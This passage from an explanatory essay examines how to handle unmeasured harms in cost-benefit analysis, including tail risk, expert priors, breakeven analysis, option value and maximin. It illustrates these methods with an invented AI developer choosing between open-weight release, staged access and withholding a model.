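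Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption. His dismal theorem shows that the amount society should give up grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero. He links the minimum to the value people put on avoiding death. If η is 2 and that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of current consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1 percent. An analyst would therefore have to include consumption losses of 99 percent or more. Cutting off the distribution earlier gives a finite answer, but one that depends on an arbitrary cut-off.

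William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem's conditions are very strong. He first objected to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Under this assumption, we would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could destroy all consumption, even if the probability of impact were 10⁻²⁰. In reality, societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

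He also argues that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, and tests this on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified version of the theorem, a lower tail exponent means a fatter tail. His estimate for all falls of at least 15 percent is 4.22. Even with an exponent of 3, he writes, the theorem would hold only if the risk-aversion coefficient were at least 4, higher than economists normally observe. (His graph measures the exponent on cumulative probabilities, and on that definition the coefficient would have to be at least 3.) For falls of more than 70 percent, which are closest to a catastrophe, his estimate is only 2.36, not far above the coefficient of 2 that Weitzman uses in his examples. The records also come from national economies that could trade with others and receive aid, so they provide little evidence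 about a worldwide collapse.

Nordhaus's objection that the theorem contains no policies matters more for choosing between options. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their enormous expected harm would be the same whatever we did, so it would not affect the choice.

Neither economist supports leaving extreme harms out. Nordhaus considers how the best distance to build from an earthquake fault changes as planners include rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing without settling, the analysis has no answer, as the theorem describes. If it settles slowly, planners still have to include some very rare earthquakes to find it. He sees no proven case of the first situation, but says extreme events are sometimes very important and analysts must be careful to include them. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than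 to its technical details. They disagree about whether the expected cost of a catastrophe could be infinite, but a finite cost can still be large enough to change a decision.

### Letting any imagined harm block a decision

The asteroid example also illustrates the argument that counting unknown harms as zero imposes discipline. People can block anything if they may name a harm of unlimited size and others must prove that its probability is exactly zero. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, quotes a version of the precautionary principle that would prohibit a risky activity until scientific evidence shows "that the damage will not occur". He points out that this standard is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt. No AI model could meet it, and neither could many products already on sale.

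Counting unmeasured harms as zero until someone measures them is as extreme as the strictest precautionary principle, in the opposite direction. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in a report that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of the strictest precautionary principle. His own model compares the expected costs of two errors, blocking a safe innovation and allowing a harmful one. If the evidence gives no way to tell safe innovations from harmful ones, the best choice depends only on which error has the higher expected cost. Counting unknown harms as zero sets the cost of allowing a harmful innovation to zero before the two errors are compared.

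The discipline argument is right that analysts need some test for which harms to consider. They could ask how the harm would come about, why one option makes it more likely than another, and what evidence would show that the worry is mistaken. A harm that fails such a test can be dropped, but passing it does not show that the harm is zero. Counting unknown harms as zero also invites manipulation, such as replacing a well-studied chemical with an unstudied one so that its unknown harms are left out of the analysis.

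### The unmeasured costs of restriction

Restrictions can cause harms that are just as hard to see. If a regulator delays a treatment, the patients who would have recovered do not appear in any record of accidents. Sunstein warns that precautions can impose high costs, remove the chance of technological "miracles" and create new risks whose probabilities are also unknown.

In *Important question*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US advocacy group that campaigns against regulation, applies this argument to AI rules. It argues that rules cause deaths by reducing incomes, because poorer people spend less on protecting their health and safety. It suggests that about $75 million of lost income causes one death, so a rule costing $1 billion would cause about 13. In its example, the rule saves 50 lives after five years, but $750 million of the cost comes out of investments that would have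 grown by 7 percent a year. The institute says the deaths from lost income would equal the lives saved after about ten years, but its own figures do not seem to support this. If the income loss that causes a death rises by 2 percent a year, as it assumes, the deaths reach 50 only after about 33 years.

The $75 million figure is also uncertain, as the institute partly acknowledges. But lost income is a real cost, and analysts who count only compliance spending miss the returns on investments that companies would otherwise have made.

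This is a reason to count more effects. If deaths from lost income belong in the analysis even though they are hard to measure, so do deaths from a dangerous product. Leaving both out gives the right difference between two options only if the omitted amounts are equal. Suppose the AI developer's staged access delays useful research worth $20 million, and open-weight release causes $65 million more harm than staged access. With both effects left out, open-weight release is ahead by $25 million. With both included, staged access is ahead by $20 million. If the delayed research were worth $60 million, open-weight release would be ahead by $20 million.

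### False alarms and ignored warnings

Counting unknown harms as zero would systematically favour new products if people usually measured benefits earlier and more easily than harms. There is some evidence that they do. A company forecasts its sales before launching a product, while harm to other people may take years to appear, and nobody may be responsible for recording it. Similarly, Masur and Posner's count of federal rules found that benefits such as prevented harms lacked figures more often than costs did. Weitzman's general explanation is that people learn little from experience about events far outside it. However, an invention's wider benefits can also take years to appear, and an analyst who considers only its first uses will miss them. These examples show that analysts can omit both harms and benefits, but not which omissions are larger.

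Past warnings provide more direct evidence. In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged that only four involved regulating a harm that was not real. One was the 1976 US vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

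The agency has also published *Late lessons from early warnings*, two collections of case studies on the opposite error. For example, British factory inspectors reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999.

Both kinds of evidence come from selected cases. The agency looked for warnings that people should have heeded, and Hansen and Tickner started from alarms prominent enough for critics to cite. Many mistaken warnings probably go unstudied, so nobody can tell from these cases what share of all warnings prove correct. But counting unknown harms as zero would be wrong even if most warnings were mistaken. If one warning in 20 is correct and the harm would cost $1 billion, the expected cost is $50 million, twice open-weight release's $25 million lead over staged access.

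### When zero is a reasonable estimate

Zero is a reasonable estimate when, for each way one option could cause a harm, the other option has an equally plausible way to cause the same damage. This is probably true of the distant effects of releasing a model on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday. Zero is also a safe approximation when the harm is too small to change the ranking of the options. In the invented example, an analyst could ignore an extra harm from open-weight release that could not plausibly exceed $1 million. But the analyst would need a rough upper limit on the harm, which is already a partial measurement of it.

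Counting an unknown harm as zero is not reasonable when people know of a way that one option makes the harm more likely, or when they have serious arguments in both directions and cannot weigh them. Assuming that uncertainties cancel out is also unsafe when each additional unit of exposure does more damage than the last, as is ignoring unlikely but extreme outcomes when nobody can put a limit on the loss.

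The developer's unmeasured harm does not meet the conditions for being counted as zero. The developer can cut off misuse only under staged access. The developer may reasonably doubt that the harm exists, but it has no equally plausible scenario in which staged access causes more of that harm.

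## Expected-value methods that give an unmeasured harm a value

An analyst who accepts that zero is the wrong figure for an unmeasured harm still has to find a better one. Several methods do this without giving up the expected-value formula. They are easiest to compare if we drop the moderate state from the invented example, so that the harm is either absent or severe. If *p* is the probability of severe harm, the expected values in millions of dollars are:

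- open-weight release: 90 − 1,000p
- staged access: 65 − 100p
- withholding: 0

### Expert guesses and Bayesian cost-benefit analysis

The most direct method is to ask someone who knows the field for a number. Masur and Posner want agencies to do this for every effect they now leave unquantified. They imagine a factory that exposes its workers to a chemical, substance X. It causes cancer in rats that eat vast amounts, a few exposed people have later developed cancer, and some workers complain of headaches, but nobody has done a proper study. A safety official wants factories to supply masks, at a cost of $1 million, and an economist replies that the benefits are zero.

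Masur and Posner make the official write down what she believes. She expects 100 workers to be exposed, each with a 1 percent chance of dying of cancer. She also thinks that half of them will have ten headaches a year and would pay $20 to avoid each one. If a life is valued at $6 million, the benefit of the masks is:

100 × 0.01 × $6,000,000 + 50 × 10 × $20 = $6,010,000

The rule now passes easily. Nearly all of the benefit depends on the 1 percent chance of cancer, which is a guess, but the masks would still be worth their cost if the true chance were 0.17 percent, about a sixth of her figure.

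Statisticians call a starting estimate like hers a prior, and Bayes' rule tells her how far to revise it when new evidence arrives:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if harmful) / P(evidence if harmless)

Suppose the factory switches to substance Y, which most people think is harmless, and a study then links Y to cancer at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance. If the official had given Y a 1 percent chance of being harmful, and the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real link, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99. That is a probability of about 14 percent, so the finding is still more likely to be a false alarm than a real harm. (Masur and Posner say that one in twenty such studies will be wrong. However, 5 percent is how often a harmless substance would produce such a result, and with these numbers about 86 percent of the positive findings would be wrong.)

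Masur and Posner call their approach only loosely Bayesian because they care mainly about making agencies revise their guesses. Agencies could no longer justify a rule that fails a cost-benefit test by mentioning unquantified benefits. They would have to publish an estimate and revisit it after, say, one or five years. The White House's regulatory review office would track how often each agency's guesses needed correcting and place less trust in the agencies with the worst records. It would also intervene when two agencies assigned different dollar values to the same harm.

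In a rule on disabled workers, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission estimated that an average accommodation, such as voice-recognition software, costs an employer $150, but it put no figure on most of the benefits. Masur and Posner think it could have guessed that a worker would pay $1,000 for an accommodation. If employers later produced good surveys showing that workers would pay only $50 or $100, the commission would have to admit that the rule fails a cost-benefit test.

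One objection is that officials will choose guesses that give the answer they want. An environmental agency could price a headache at $1,000 and a business-friendly one at a cent. Masur and Posner reply that zero is even more arbitrary than an honest guess, and that reviewers who suspect an agency of bias should distrust all of its work, not just its guesses. This only partly answers the objection. They also say that an experienced official may be unable to explain why she thinks a chemical is dangerous, and a reviewer would struggle to tell such expertise from bias.

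Replacing zero with a guess doesn't always change the decision. For the mercury rule that the Supreme Court rejected, Masur and Posner suppose that mercury gives each of 16.7 million exposed adults a 1 in 50,000 risk of a fatal heart attack. Cutting mercury by 2 percent would then prevent about 6.7 deaths, worth about $49.5 million at $7.4 million each (they give $48.9 million). That is about ten times the $5 million that the agency counted, but far less than the rule's $9.6 billion cost.

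In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) suggests that agencies use expert elicitation, a careful survey of experts' views on how likely different levels of harm are. Including people from outside the agency makes it less likely that colleagues will reinforce each other's views. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using expert probabilities for the risks of AI, noting that the engineers who warned of danger to the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision makers have to work with rough and disputed estimates.

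Suppose three experts tell the AI developer that the probability of severe harm is 1, 3 and 10 percent. Open-weight release is ahead by $16 million on the first estimate, while staged access is ahead by $2 million on the second and $65 million on the third. If the developer gives the experts equal weight, the average is 4.7 percent and staged access is ahead by $17 million. Without the most pessimistic expert, the average would be 2 percent and the developer would choose open-weight release instead.

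Planning to revise a guess later is most useful when the decision can be revised too. A school can change its lunches again if the new ones don't improve children's health. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take the model back if it then finds that its prior was too low, although it can make a better guess next time.

### Breakeven analysis

In breakeven analysis, the analyst calculates how large or how likely an unmeasured harm would have to be to change the decision, and then asks whether it could plausibly be that large or that likely. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) uses the example of a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of quantifiable costs. Unquantified costs would have to exceed $5 million for total costs to outweigh the benefits.

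The AI developer can calculate the probability at which staged access becomes better than open-weight release. It is the difference in measured benefits divided by the difference in severe harm:

p* = (90 − 65) / (1,000 − 100) = 2.8%

Above 9 percent, open-weight release has a negative expected value, so even withholding the model would be better. That threshold matters only if staged access is not possible, because staged access is still worth $56 million at 9 percent.

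Staff who disagree about whether the probability is 5 or 15 percent can still agree on staged access, since both figures are above the break-even probability of 2.8 percent. But if they can only narrow it to between 1 and 10 percent, they still don't know which option is better. They can also assume a probability and calculate how large the harm would have to be to change the choice. At a probability of 1 percent, staged access is better only if open-weight release would cause over $2.5 billion more harm than staged access would.

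In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends breakeven analysis for agencies that cannot quantify an important effect. One of his examples is a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation's main estimates were $546 million to $620 million for the costs and $265 million to $396 million for the quantified benefits. For the rule to break even, the unquantified benefits had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. They included easier parking and sparing parents the lifelong anguish of having killed their own child. Breakeven analysis shows how much the department was implicitly claiming these benefits were worth, though it does not put a price on that anguish.

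The prison rape rules are a similar case. The Justice Department valued preventing the forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. The rules cost $468.5 million a year, so they would break even if they prevented about 1,500 such rapes a year at the lower value, or about 980 at the higher one.

Sunstein suggests judging whether an effect is likely to reach the breakeven point by looking for upper and lower limits on its value, or by comparing it with something that already has a price. If neither is possible, the agency should say what information is missing and what conditions would justify the rule.

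Upper and lower limits on costs and benefits can settle a decision without probabilities. Sunstein later described a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule should go ahead because even its lowest benefit exceeds its cost. By the same reasoning, regulators should not ban a technology with costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion.

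Sunstein accepts that the method fails when the limits are too wide. If a technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, its net value could be anything from a $900 billion loss to a $900 billion gain. Knowing the breakeven point doesn't help if nobody can say whether the true value is likely to be above or below it.

Masur and Posner think the calculation is pointless even in easier cases. They discuss Sunstein's example of a clean-water rule that costs $200 million. If it improves 20 small, rarely used water bodies, each improvement must be worth $10 million, which seems implausible. If it improves 200,000 often used ones, each needs to be worth only $1,000. Masur and Posner argue that anyone who finds one of these figures plausible has already roughly estimated the benefit, and should publish the estimate so others can test it. A judgment about plausibility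 is a kind of estimate, but it is often much easier to say that a number is above 2.8 percent than to say what it is, and people who would never agree on an estimate may agree on that.

Farber's criticisms are more serious. Agencies use breakeven analysis when they don't know enough to make a good estimate, so their upper and lower limits may be unreliable too. Farber lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, such as terrorists using passenger jets as weapons and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown.

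He also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the breakeven point. Suppose open-weight release has a 95 percent chance of causing $5 million more harm than staged access and a 5 percent chance of causing $900 million more. The extra harm will very likely be below the $25 million breakeven point, but its expected value is about $50 million, so staged access is better.

Comparisons with things that already have a price can also mislead. Sunstein thinks it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter's life as highly as a human life. Farber replies that the standard value of a human life, about $9 million at the time, is based on wages for risky jobs, while an otter's value would come from things like tourism, its role in the ecosystem and what people would give up to protect it. The two figures measure such different things that intuition is a poor guide to which is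 larger.

Finally, breakeven analysis can make a decision look like a yes-or-no choice. Several commentators asked the Justice Department to strengthen the prison rape rules because the proposed version passed the breakeven test so easily. The department refused, and Farber thinks the pass-or-fail framing made it easier to refuse. Similarly, an AI developer that compares open-weight release only with withholding the model would approve release at any probability below 9 percent, although staged access is the better choice from 2.8 percent upwards.

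### Allowing for a faulty analysis

A developer may have a safety analysis that puts the probability of severe harm far below the breakeven point. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of harm if the analysis is right. The theory behind it may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. To allow for this, the analyst can write the probability of a harm X as:

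P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the analysis, so making the same analysis more precise would hardly change the result. Checking it by an independent method could help much more.

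Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. Even if the argument behind such a number had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a million chance of disaster, the overall risk would be 10⁻¹², which is very small but at least 10²⁸ times the stated probability.

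The correction can matter for less extreme estimates too. Suppose the AI developer estimates a 0.1 percent probability of severe harm, which favours open-weight release. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the developer missed the main way people could misuse the model, in which case the probability of severe harm would be 30 percent. The overall probability is then about 3.1 percent, which makes staged access slightly better.

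The weak point is the probability of harm if the analysis is flawed. The analysis can't provide this probability, so the developer must again guess about an unmeasured harm. In the one-in-a-billion example, reducing this guess from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the overall risk to about two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that a tiny estimate may be unreliable, but not how large the risk is.

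Allowing for the chance that an analysis is flawed can also lower the estimated risk. If an analysis puts the probability of harm at 50 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is flawed and the probability is actually 1 percent, the overall probability is about 45 percent.

### Option value

A developer that starts with staged access can still publish the model later, but one that starts with an open-weight release cannot go back. The analysis so far has left out this difference by treating the developer's choice as final. Option value is the extra value of a choice that one can change after learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as building on undeveloped land.

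Suppose the developer earns the measured benefits in each of two years. Severe harm, if it is real, causes its loss only once. A year of staged access shows for certain whether the harm is real. If it isn't, the developer publishes the model in the second year, and if it is, the developer withdraws the model. The expected values in millions of dollars are:

- open-weight release now: 2 × 90 − 1,000p = 180 − 1,000p
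- staged access for both years, without learning: 2 × 65 − 100p = 130 − 100p
- staged access first, then deciding: 65 − 100p + 90(1 − p) = 155 − 190p

| Probability of severe harm | Open-weight release now | Staged access for both years | Staged access first, then deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 | 129 | 153 |
| 4% | 140 | 126 | 147 |
| 10% | 80 | 120 | 136 |

Without learning, staged access is better than open-weight release only if the probability of severe harm is above 5.6 percent. With learning, the threshold falls to 3.1 percent. At 4 percent, a developer that ignored the chance to learn would publish the model at once and give up about $7 million of expected value. (If the developer could continue staged access after finding the harm, with no further loss, the threshold would be 2.9 percent.)

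Starting with staged access also costs the developer $25 million if there is no harm, because it means waiting a year to publish. So if the probability of harm is 1 percent, the developer does better to publish immediately.

The result depends heavily on how much the developer learns. Suppose a year of staged access reveals a real harm only with probability *d*, and the developer publishes the model if it finds nothing. The expected value of starting with staged access becomes:

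155 − 190p − 810p(1 − d)

If *d* is 90 percent, the threshold rises only from 3.1 to 3.4 percent. But if *d* is 50 percent, this plan is never the best one, because either publishing at once or keeping staged access for both years is better, whatever the probability of severe harm. The trial is worth acting on only if it would reveal a real harm more than about 56 percent of the time. The chance of detection could easily be lower than that for a harm that takes three years to appear, or that only arises when people alter the model's parameters on their own computers.

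Option value can favour either caution or faster adoption, depending on how people learn about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes two earlier economic models that differ on this point. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which is a reason to delay using AI. In Gans's model, they learn by using AI, which can justify adopting it faster as long as they can reverse the decision.

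### A model of two-stage approval

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro and colleagues apply option value to AI regulation. Their model has one developer, N households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

Each user gains *u* from the system but may also suffer some harm from it. In addition, each user causes some harm to every household. An example would be social media that makes politics more hostile even for people who don't use it. The regulator should allow immediate release to everyone if:

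u − σᵢ² ≥ (N + χ) × σₑ²

σᵢ² is the expected harm to the user, and σₑ² is the expected harm that each user causes each household. χ is 1 if the developer also suffers this harm and 0 otherwise.

If the system fails this condition, the regulator requires a test. A larger test is more likely to produce information but exposes more people to harm. The chance of learning something from *n* users is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number that guarantees a result and α is less than 1, so the first few users are the most informative. The best size for the test is:

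n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

Λ is the expected future gain from the information, per household, divided by the expected loss now from each test user. Suppose the two periods count equally and the system is worth $50 to each user, after subtracting the expected harm to that user, but each user causes an expected $60 of harm to others. Immediate release would then lose $10 per user. A test that produces information has a 10 percent chance of showing that the system in fact yields a net gain of $10 per user. The regulator approves the system if the test shows this and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw it. The expected future gain is therefore $1 per household, and Λ is 1/10. If testing a tenth of the population is certain to produce information and α is one half, the best test covers 2.5 percent of the population and has a 50 percent chance of producing information.

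Guerreiro and colleagues argue that a tax on harm would not work as well. They assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society. A developer that thinks its system is harmless expects to pay little tax on any damage, so it releases the system too readily. The regulator could instead tax the expected damage in advance, but to set the right rate it would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their taxes by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it applies whatever the developer believes. In the model, requiring tests before deciding whether to approve a system gives the best possible outcome for society.

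This conclusion depends on Guerreiro and colleagues' modelling choices. In an earlier version, they found that requiring approval or testing was "insufficient" and recommended combining compulsory tests with liability for harm. The current version also assumes that tests have no fixed costs and that withdrawing a system prevents any further harm, so the model is closer to staged access than to open-weight release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the AI developer Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of this kind of testing.

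They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then allows any system whose expected benefits are at least as large as its expected harms and forbids the rest. This leaves out a reversible trial before an irreversible release. In the two-year example, the rule allows open-weight release at any probability of severe harm up to 18 percent, because 180 − 1,000p is positive below that point. A developer that could try staged access first should do so at 3.1 percent or higher.

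The model also covers a narrower kind of uncertainty than its description suggests. Guerreiro and colleagues say that regulators should intervene when uncertainty is high, but in their model high uncertainty is the same thing as high expected harm, because effects are zero on average and harm is the square of the effect, as in the earlier lake example. They also judge the best outcome by the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator with no basis for estimating σₑ² could not tell whether a system should go to everyone, to a small test group or to nobody.

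## Decision rules that need no probabilities

The expected-value methods all need a probability for the harm, even if it is only a guess or a range. A developer without one can still use the table of net results from the invented example, which shows what each option yields if the harm is absent, moderate or severe. Each option is best in one of the three states, so the developer also needs a rule for comparing the rows.

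### Four rules applied to one table

Under maximin, the developer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −$910 million for open-weight release, −$35 million for staged access and $0 for withholding, so the developer withholds the model.

Minimax regret compares each option with what the developer could have had. The regret of an option in a given state is the best result available in that state minus the result of the option. The developer picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is staged access:

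| Option ($ million) | Regret if none | Regret if moderate | Regret if severe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open-weight release | 0 | 40 | 910 | 910 |
| B: staged access | 25 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| C: withholding | 90 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

Equal weighting applies the principle of indifference and treats the three states as equally likely. The averages are −$270 million for open-weight release, $26.7 million for staged access and $0 for withholding, so staged access again ranks first.

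The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the worst and best outcomes in 1951:

score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism. At 1 the rule is the same as maximin, and at 0 the developer looks only at the best outcome, a rule called maximax. The scores in millions of dollars are:

- open-weight release: 90 − 1,000α
- staged access: 65 − 100α
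- withholding: 0

Open-weight release has the highest score if α is below about 0.03, staged access if it is between 0.03 and 0.65, and withholding if it is higher.

These are the same formulas as in the two-state version of the example, with α in place of the probability *p*. Unlike *p*, which is a belief about the world, α is an attitude to risk that evidence cannot prove wrong. However, a developer that can't say whether *p* is above 2.8 percent may find it just as hard to decide whether α should be.

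### How the choice depends on the list

In the first three states, withholding has no bad outcome. Suppose the developer thinks of a fourth state, in which the model would have prevented a disaster. Withholding then costs $1,000 million, while open-weight release and staged access do as well as they would if there were no harm. The worst outcome of withholding is now the worst in the table, so maximin favours staged access. Adding the fourth state changes the developer's decision, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the harm from release.

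Staged access is still the best option under minimax regret and equal weighting. Its maximum regret is 35, compared with 910 and 1,090 for the other two options, and its average is 36, compared with −180 and −250. The weighted rule gives a different result for a pessimistic developer. Withholding was the best option when α was above 0.65, but now it is never the best, because its score of −1,000α is always below that of open-weight release.

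As with the coloured books, the result of equal weighting depends on how finely the developer divides the states. If the developer splits the single severe state into four, such as severe harm through fraud, hacking, harassment and sabotage, and gives each one the original state's figures, the average for staged access falls to −$4.2 million and withholding becomes the best choice.

Dividing a state in this way does not affect minimax regret, but adding an option can change which of the existing options it favours. Suppose the developer could also keep the model private and spend $50 million on defences against similar models from other companies. The defences are worth nothing if there is no harm, $50 million if it is moderate and $110 million if it is severe. This option has a maximum regret of $140 million, so the developer would not choose it. But it raises the best result in the severe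 state from $0 to $60 million, which increases the maximum regret of staged access to $95 million. Withholding stays at $90 million and is now the best choice, even though the outcomes of staged access and withholding have not changed.

The weighted rule uses only each option's best and worst outcomes. If staged access lost $30 million in the moderate state instead of gaining $50 million, its score would not change, but its average across the original three states would fall to zero.

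### When maximin is reasonable

Sunstein explains the appeal of maximin with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems sensible to give up the chance of an extra $50.

John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. He gave three conditions:

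- the chooser cannot assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them;
- the chooser cares very little about gaining more than maximin guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle, under which people should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Some people defend the precautionary principle on moral grounds, such as duties to future generations, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, philosophers also discuss it as a principle of rational choice under uncertainty or ignorance. Hopster, who defends precaution as a rule for cases where cost-benefit analysis gives no answer, reports that scholars of the principle all seem to agree that the threat must be realistic.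 But as Sunstein points out, people who call a threat unrealistic are already roughly judging its probability.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim that the principle matches our intuitions about such cases, and argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match them better.

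In the invented example, the conditions give the developer a reason to prefer staged access to open-weight release. The developer would give up at most $25 million and avoid a worst case $875 million worse than that of staged access. The conditions don't support withholding over staged access, because the developer would give up as much as $65 million to avoid a net loss of $35 million. But this comparison offsets other people's losses with the developer's gains, and people who would suffer the $100 million of harm and receive none of the benefits could reasonably disagree with it.

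### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein mainly objects that Rawls's conditions make maximin almost trivial. If we care little about what we give up, we should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe. In real disputes, precaution is usually expensive. He argues that countries following maximin on climate change would spend so much on cutting emissions that energy prices, unemployment and poverty would rise.

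Precaution can also sacrifice large benefits. Sunstein imagines a technology that would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin, regulators should ban it. Gardiner gave genetically modified crops as one case for precaution, but Sunstein notes that strict regulation could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. He thinks Gardiner's example and Elster's use of maximin against nuclear power now look badly out of date.

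A society that follows maximin may run out of money, even if it is willing to pay. Suppose it faces ten possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and ten lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. It may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely hazards.

Precautions can also create uncertain risks. Sunstein argued in *Paralyzing Principle* (Cato Institute, 2002) that the precautionary principle therefore "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". The fourth state in the invented example shows the problem, since a developer that must avoid any option that might end in disaster can neither publish the model nor withhold it. Maximin at least gives an answer here, because it compares how bad the disasters are.

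Sunstein also rejects the common objection that only infinitely risk-averse people would use maximin. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of ruin. Sunstein replies that this example supplies the probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for people who have none. He concedes that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin could still require them to eliminate it, whatever the cost.

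Sunstein used to be more favourable to maximin. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he called it appealing "whenever uncertainty is present". His 2020 article *Maximin* concludes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, with exceptions that include Knightian uncertainty. By 2024 he thought it made most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the others', the possible gains are similar and precaution does not cost too much. He would check this with a rough cost-benefit comparison of the best and worst outcomes. He still supports strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

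### Farber's weighted rule

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, applies Hurwicz's weighted rule to regulation to keep the attention to catastrophe without ignoring the benefits. He calls this the α-precautionary principle. In Sunstein's technology example, the score for allowing the technology, in millions of dollars, is 2,000(1 − α) − 10α, where α is the weight on the worst case. Regulators would ban the technology only if they set α above 99.5 percent.

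Officials who use the rule have to identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how pessimistic to be in balancing them. Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand these choices, whereas experts doing a conventional analysis may hide the same value judgments in technical assumptions. OMB could publish standard values of α and review any agency that departed from them.

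Farber tries the rule on climate change. If doing nothing causes $1 trillion of damage at worst and none at best, and α is 0.5, society should be willing to pay $500 billion to avoid the risk. He then assumes a far more optimistic society, with an α of 0.01, and a best case in which warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion. In the worst case, civilisation collapses at a cost of $1,000 trillion. In trillions of dollars, the cost of doing nothing is:

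0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1 ≈ 9

(Farber takes the cost of collapse from Nordhaus, whose figure of $10¹⁶ is $10,000 trillion, not $1,000 trillion. Using $10,000 trillion would raise the result to about $99 trillion.) The apparent conclusion that even optimists should pay for precaution depends on the worst case they consider. With a worst case of $1 trillion, the same optimists would expect a gain of almost $1 trillion from doing nothing. The second question, which Farber has no formula for answering, can therefore matter more than the third.

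Farber reaches a different conclusion about nanotechnology, which uses particles so small that they may behave differently from larger amounts of the same substance. Its potential benefits include cancer treatments and clean water, but some particles damage the lungs of mice. Because the best case is so good, he would not hold back research. He would study the hazards and, until more is known, restrict uses that could expose the public.

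The rule also gives officials a practical way to avoid Weitzman's infinite expected losses. They can cut off the distribution at a plausible worst case, then give that case a heavy weight to make up for the worse cases they left out.

Economists have had trouble finding a theoretical basis for the weighted rule. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes an attempt to derive a general version of it from basic principles of choice. When the list of states is finite, that derivation allows only an α of 0 or 1, which removes the balancing that made the rule attractive.

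### Ranges of probability and the smooth-ambiguity model

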